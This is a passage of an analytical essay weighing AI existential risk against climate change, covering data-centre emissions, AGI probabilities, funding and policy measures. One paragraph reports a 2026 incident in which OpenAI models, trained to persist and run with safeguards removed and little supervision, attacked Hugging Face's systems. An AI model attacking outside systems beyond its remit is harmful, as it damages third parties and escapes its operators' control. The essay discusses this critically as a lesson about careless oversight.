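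They write that AI's energy demand will reach 3% of global consumption by 2030. Their source, the United Nations University report *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (UNU-INWEH, 2026), projects that data centres will use 945 TWh. That is about 3% of the world's electricity but only 0.8% of its final energy use, and it includes data centres that have little to do with AI. The report estimates the resulting emissions at 399 million tonnes, or 0.7% of the 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases that people emitted in 2025.

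Hattiangadi and colleagues also say that emissions must fall 18% by the end of the decade for even a slim chance of avoiding catastrophe. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) explains that this cut is for the path with the smallest possible overshoot of 1.5°C, so missing it would not by itself mean catastrophe. Closing every data centre in 2030 would provide less than 4% of the 10.5-billion-tonne cut, while governments' pledges fall short by 6–8 billion tonnes. A year of data-centre emissions at the 2030 level would make the world reach any temperature threshold about three days sooner.

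The essay's case is stronger if it includes AI-driven economic growth. In Ye and colleagues' two AI scenarios, AI adds 0.1°C and 0.8°C of warming by 2100 under weak climate policy. But the larger increase requires AI to transform the world economy, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's doubts about AI progress.

If AI added 0.1°C of warming, and this raised the existential risk from climate change by a tenth, from Ord's estimate of 0.1% to 0.11%, then AI would add 1 in 10,000 to existential risk through the climate. The essay's ranking would hold only if the direct existential risk from AI were lower than that.

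### Is the risk from AI minuscule?

In a paper, Alan Chan and others, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, predict that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. Hattiangadi and colleagues respond that progress could stall without better hardware, data or training methods, or without some idea nobody has had yet. They also ask why machines should be expected to work out how to build machines more intelligent than people if people don't know how to do it.

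Earlier results weaken this argument. In 2023 FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system built on a language model, found a set of points in an eight-dimensional grid, with no three in a line, that was larger than any mathematicians had known. In 2025 the company's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used to train Google's Gemini models, cutting their training time by 1%.

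AI can therefore find methods that people have failed to find. But a computer can check results like these quickly, while new ways of training AI may need slow and expensive experiments. The results don't show that AI will soon automate its own development, and Chan's date could easily be wrong.

But the essay moves from "highly uncertain" to "vanishingly slim", which does not follow. The risk can be split into two parts:

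chance of catastrophe = chance of AGI × chance of catastrophe if people build it

If the chance of AGI this century is 50% and the chance of catastrophe after that is 2%, the risk is 1%. If the chance of catastrophe after AGI stays at 2%, the risk falls to 0.01% only if the chance of AGI is 0.5%. The lack of a precise plan for building AGI does not justify 99.5% confidence that nobody will build it in the next 74 years.

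Hattiangadi and colleagues are more convincing about a security breach in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They reject the claim that the models "went rogue". OpenAI had trained the models to persist, removed many safeguards and left them running for weeks with too little supervision. OpenAI was therefore responsible, and comparing the models to disobedient employees is misleading. Still, an AI system can do serious damage without having intentions, and careless operators are one reason to worry about more capable systems.

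### Could advanced AI solve climate change?

Some AI developers hope that AGI will end the climate crisis, perhaps by inventing cheap ways to remove carbon dioxide. If they are right, slowing AI down would lead to more warming. If AI would halve the world's emissions from the year it arrived, a one-year delay would add about 22 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and 0.01°C of warming. Based on the earlier figure of 100 million deaths, that would cause roughly 700,000 deaths.

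A 0.008% chance of human extinction amounts to the same number of expected deaths. If delaying AI by a year cut the extinction risk from AI by more than 0.008 percentage points, the delay would save more lives than would be lost through its effect on the climate. This calculation leaves out AI's other possible benefits, such as new medicines, but it uses a generous estimate of how much AI would help the climate, since even an excellent design for a power station needs a site, a permit and several years of construction.

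Waiting for AI to solve climate change would be risky. If governments put off emissions cuts for ten years, they would add about 0.2°C of warming. If AI then failed to help, removing the extra 430 billion tonnes of emissions at $100 a tonne would cost $43 trillion. An article on illuminem also points out that AI doesn't have to become generally intelligent to help the climate. Faster AI expansion is increasing demand for fossil fuels. McKibben, in *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman telling US senators that powering AI in the short term "probably looks like more natural gas".

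### Known harm against conjecture

*The Catastrophe We Prefer to Imagine* (Prideaux, 2026) objects that people are more captivated by an imagined AI apocalypse than by climate disasters already under way. Prideaux describes a gathering soon after deadly floods in Nepal. Several people there huddled excitedly around a phone showing a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. The argument for putting known harm first is that there is better evidence for it, the victims are real people, and help can reach them now.

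Critics also distrust the people giving the warnings. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. Companies do have a reason to exaggerate how powerful their products will become. But the danger could still be large, and some of the people warning about it have no product to sell.

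The preference for known harm supports flood relief more clearly than emissions cuts, whose benefits come mostly after the middle of the century. In the 1980s, the same preference would have been a reason to ignore carbon dioxide. It is strongest as an objection to the last row of the table, where a 0.0025% risk is decisive because the calculation includes 8 trillion hypothetical lives. Nobody can tell a 0.0025% risk from one ten times smaller, so a ranking that depends on the difference is close to arbitrary.

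### Do the two causes compete?

Warnings about AI could draw attention away from other problems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation. Throughout, participants worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

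The experiments measured opinions soon after people read a few headlines, and did not ask about climate change. A study of a real emergency, the Covid pandemic, fills part of this gap. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain before the pandemic and again in June 2020, and found little sign that their concern about climate change had fallen. People can evidently worry about more than one danger. But newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, and neither study measured whether covering or debating one danger leaves less of either for another.

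Climate change and AI safety also draw different supporters. The philosophy blog post *Existential Risks in an Age of Science* (nescio13, 2026) describes people alarmed by warming and people alarmed by AI as almost completely distinct groups. Many of the largest AI-safety donors made their money in technology and might not otherwise give it to climate groups. *Robust to Risk* (Ackva, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a guide for climate donors, blames the climate movement's recent setbacks partly on its own mistakes, such as overestimating support for climate policy and investing too little outside progressive circles.

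Competition for electricity is more direct. A clean power station that supplies a data centre cannot also replace a coal plant, and both may need the same scarce grid connection.

### Measures that help with both

A clean-power rule could require each new data centre to pay for new low-carbon generation that supplies it hour by hour. If the rule covered all data centres, it could avoid up to 0.7% of world greenhouse gas emissions. It might also slow AI where clean power is scarce, but it would delay a centre that stores hospital records as much as one that trains the most advanced models. Aczel and colleagues warn in the United Nations University report that low-carbon electricity can still use a lot of water or land, so the rule would need limits on those too.

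A carbon price does far more for the climate because it also covers the rest of the economy, but it would hardly slow AI. At $100 a tonne, it would add about 4 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour of the electricity in the UN University's projection. An AI chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, would cost an extra 6 cents an hour to run, about 3% of the $2 an hour that 80,000 Hours uses as a rough running cost. Companies would look for cleaner power but would have little reason to build less.

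By contrast, slower AI expansion would help the climate only slightly. If data centres grew half as much as projected between 2025 and 2030, emissions would be about 105 million tonnes a year lower, or 0.2% of the world total. The safety benefit could be much larger if researchers and governments use the extra time well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to pace their development for safety reasons, and the critics' November essay calls for less reckless expansion for the sake of the climate.

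These groups could support the same law, but its details would matter because safety depends mostly on the few most capable systems, while emissions depend on total electricity use. A limit on training the largest models would barely reduce emissions if everyday use kept growing. To address both safety and emissions, a law would need to limit dangerous capabilities and regulate electricity use.

### Donors, researchers and governments

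The test of scale, solvability and neglectedness suits a donor best, because a donor chooses where to add a small amount. Its result could soon change, because AI safety may receive much more money. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the head of Coefficient Giving, the largest AI-safety funder, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since gone public, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. If 15% of the $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive nearly as much as climate philanthropy does.

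That money could also disappear. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value, since many AI-safety donors' wealth depends on those companies. A donor whose money comes from elsewhere might be especially useful in a crash, although a crash could mean dangerous AI is further away.

A researcher's skills are harder to move between fields than money. In the starting example, with a 3% AI risk, a dollar for AI safety does about 11 times as much good as one for climate work. If the same ratio applied to people's work, a climate scientist who was 20 times as productive in her own field than in AI safety would do more good by staying there. 80,000 Hours likewise advises taking an excellent opportunity on a lower-ranked problem over a mediocre one on a top-ranked problem. It also notes that few researchers study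 how climate change interacts with other catastrophic risks, a topic that would suit someone with climate training.

A government doesn't have to choose one danger, because it can adopt every measure whose benefits exceed its costs. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage, an emissions cut that costs $50 a tonne is worth making whether or not AI is dangerous. The benefits of AI rules can also exceed their costs, even without counting future generations. 80,000 Hours says many US agencies will spend over $1 million to save a life. At $1 million a life, cutting the extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points would be worth about $34 billion for the 340 million people in the United States alone.

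Officials' time is harder to expand than a budget, so governments may still have to decide what to do first. Keeping emissions level for another year adds about 0.02°C of warming, and later cuts can partly make up for it. An AI safety rule introduced a year after the system it was meant to control may be too late to help.
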